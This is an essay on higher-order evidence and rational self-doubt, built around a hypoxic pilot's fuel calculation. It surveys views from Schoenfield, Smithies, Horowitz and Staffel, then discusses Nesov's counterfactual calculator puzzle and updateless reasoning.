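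It isn't obvious how far Aisha's confidence should fall. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, considers treating one's own reasoning as a measuring instrument. Suppose you are 80% sure that the wall next door is red. You go in, it looks red, and you become surer. Then you learn that your colour vision is no better than chance. You should go back to 80%, because how the wall looks to you is not evidence of its colour. By the same reasoning, Aisha should return to the confidence she had before the calculation, which may not be 50%.

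The opposing view is that sound reasoning still justifies its conclusion after a warning that the reasoner may be impaired. In an example from Smithies, a pilot over Arizona correctly works out that there is enough fuel for a detour to the Grand Canyon and only later learns of possible hypoxia. The warning doesn't change how far the plane can fly. If the pilot's information guaranteed enough fuel before the warning, it still does afterwards, and it seems odd that rationality should require anyone to doubt what their own information guarantees. Smithies argues that an ideally rational thinker would never be wrong about what their evidence supports, and gives a separate account for thinkers who fall short of that ideal.

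The obvious objection is that this is dogmatic. If Aisha had passengers, it would be very irresponsible of her to set off across the Pacific after such a warning.

Others who think that the reasoning stands, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Williamson, say Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel but also accept that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that after ten such calculations, Aisha would believe all ten conclusions, so she could count ten successes and decide that hypoxia doesn't affect her.

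A small mismatch between the two beliefs may be reasonable, though. Someone looking at a clock with no markings might think the minute hand is probably at 20 but possibly at 19 or 21. If it is at 19 or 21, they should have been less confident in 20. So they have some reason to think their confidence in 20 is too high, and none to think it is too low. But this mismatch is much smaller than that of someone who is nearly certain of a conclusion while believing their reasoning is no better than a coin toss.

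The rule that one should lower one's confidence in such cases faces two objections. Thomas Kelly objects that it makes rationality too easy, because a pilot who botched the calculation and then dropped to 50% would end up with the same confidence as Aisha, and the mistake would no longer count against the pilot. Christensen replies that Aisha is still more rational overall, because she did every step properly. The second objection is that if intelligent people disagree about the rule, it seems to follow from the rule itself that its supporters should be less confident in it.

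Schoenfield finds another problem with treating reasoning as an instrument. Suppose that Aisha should be unsure about the fuel until she gets a "reading" from her own reasoning. Then the gauges alone support neither conclusion. But her reading is that the gauges do support one of them, so that reading must be false, and she could work this out.

Schoenfield suggests getting round this by distinguishing what someone would say at once from what they would say after thinking for as long as they liked. Most people asked whether 23 × 27 is 621 would have no idea at first but would be sure after a minute. When forming the quick opinion, a person can treat the result of the longer reflection as an expert's report, and stop trusting the expert once they learn about the hypoxia. This describes what people do when they doubt their reasoning, and Schoenfield doesn't offer it as a theory of perfect rationality.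 A feeling of knowing fits this account quite naturally, as an early forecast of what reflection will produce.

In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel makes a related distinction between attitudes that conclude a piece of reasoning and attitudes that people form along the way. If a warning turns Aisha's conclusion back into an attitude of the second kind, she has to reopen her calculation, even though every step is complete and correct.

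It seems right to advise a pilot in her position to lower her confidence. A pilot who reasoned well and one who reasoned badly would have the same feeling of certainty and the same warning, so neither can reliably follow the rule "trust your reasoning if it was sound." The readings may still support her conclusion, and she can radio them to someone with plenty of oxygen to check.

Most real cases are less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a hypothetical witness who saw a murder at close range, confidently picks number 3 from a line-up, and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. This gives the witness some reason for doubt, but the research is about witnesses in general, and this one had an unusually good view. Nobody has a general rule for weighing such research against the details of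 a particular case.

### Nesov's calculator

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory, devised a puzzle about whether a result can be used outside the situation that produced it. In it, you are taking a test that asks whether the value of a complicated formula is even or odd, and you have no idea which. You type the formula into a calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes errors at random. It displays "even", so you are 99% sure that the value is even.

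Omega, a perfectly reliable being common in such puzzles, then asks you about a counterfactual world where the formula is the same but the calculator displayed "odd". You have to decide what Omega will write on the test sheet in that world.

One answer is "even", because the formula has the same value in both worlds and you are 99% sure that the value is even. The other calculator has therefore probably made a mistake, and you can correct it.

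The other answer is "odd", which you reach by choosing a rule before you touch the calculator. If the sheet in each world follows the calculator in that world, it will be right 99% of the time. Suppose instead that the rule is to write "even" when you see "even", and to have Omega write "even" in the world where the calculator displays "odd". Every sheet will read "even" regardless of the formula's value, and half of them will be wrong. Choosing the best rule in advance, and sticking to it whatever you learn later, is called updateless reasoning.

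Nesov extended this to proofs. Suppose you used a method that errs once in a trillion times, while in the counterfactual world an old calculator that errs one time in ten gives the opposite answer. Nesov argued that updateless reasoning still favours following the old calculator in that world. Even a proof leaves some chance of error, and knowledge seems to apply only to the event that produced it.

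Some readers objected that the puzzle doesn't specify how Omega chooses the other world. One said you should answer "even" if Omega changed only the display, but "odd" if it repaired a fault inside the calculator. Another reader replaced the formula with a coin in a sealed box and the calculator with a scanner, and found the puzzle unchanged. Nesov agreed. He had chosen a mathematical question to show that proof doesn't provide a special kind of knowledge that avoids the problem.

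But mathematics does seem to differ from the coin case, because the coin could have landed the other way, while a formula whose value is even could not have been odd. The advantage of the "odd" answer, 99% against 50%, comes from averaging over both values, one of which is impossible. A supporter can reply that both values were possible as far as you knew before the calculation, and that logical induction also assigns probabilities to unproved statements. This justifies using the average beforehand, but it is less clear why you should keep using it once you have a proof.

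The claim about knowledge also goes further than the puzzle supports. Even if you should let Omega write "odd", that is a conclusion about what to do, and you could still know that the value is even. Similarly, a teacher who has agreed to let pupils hand in their own answers will leave a wrong answer on the page while knowing that it is wrong.
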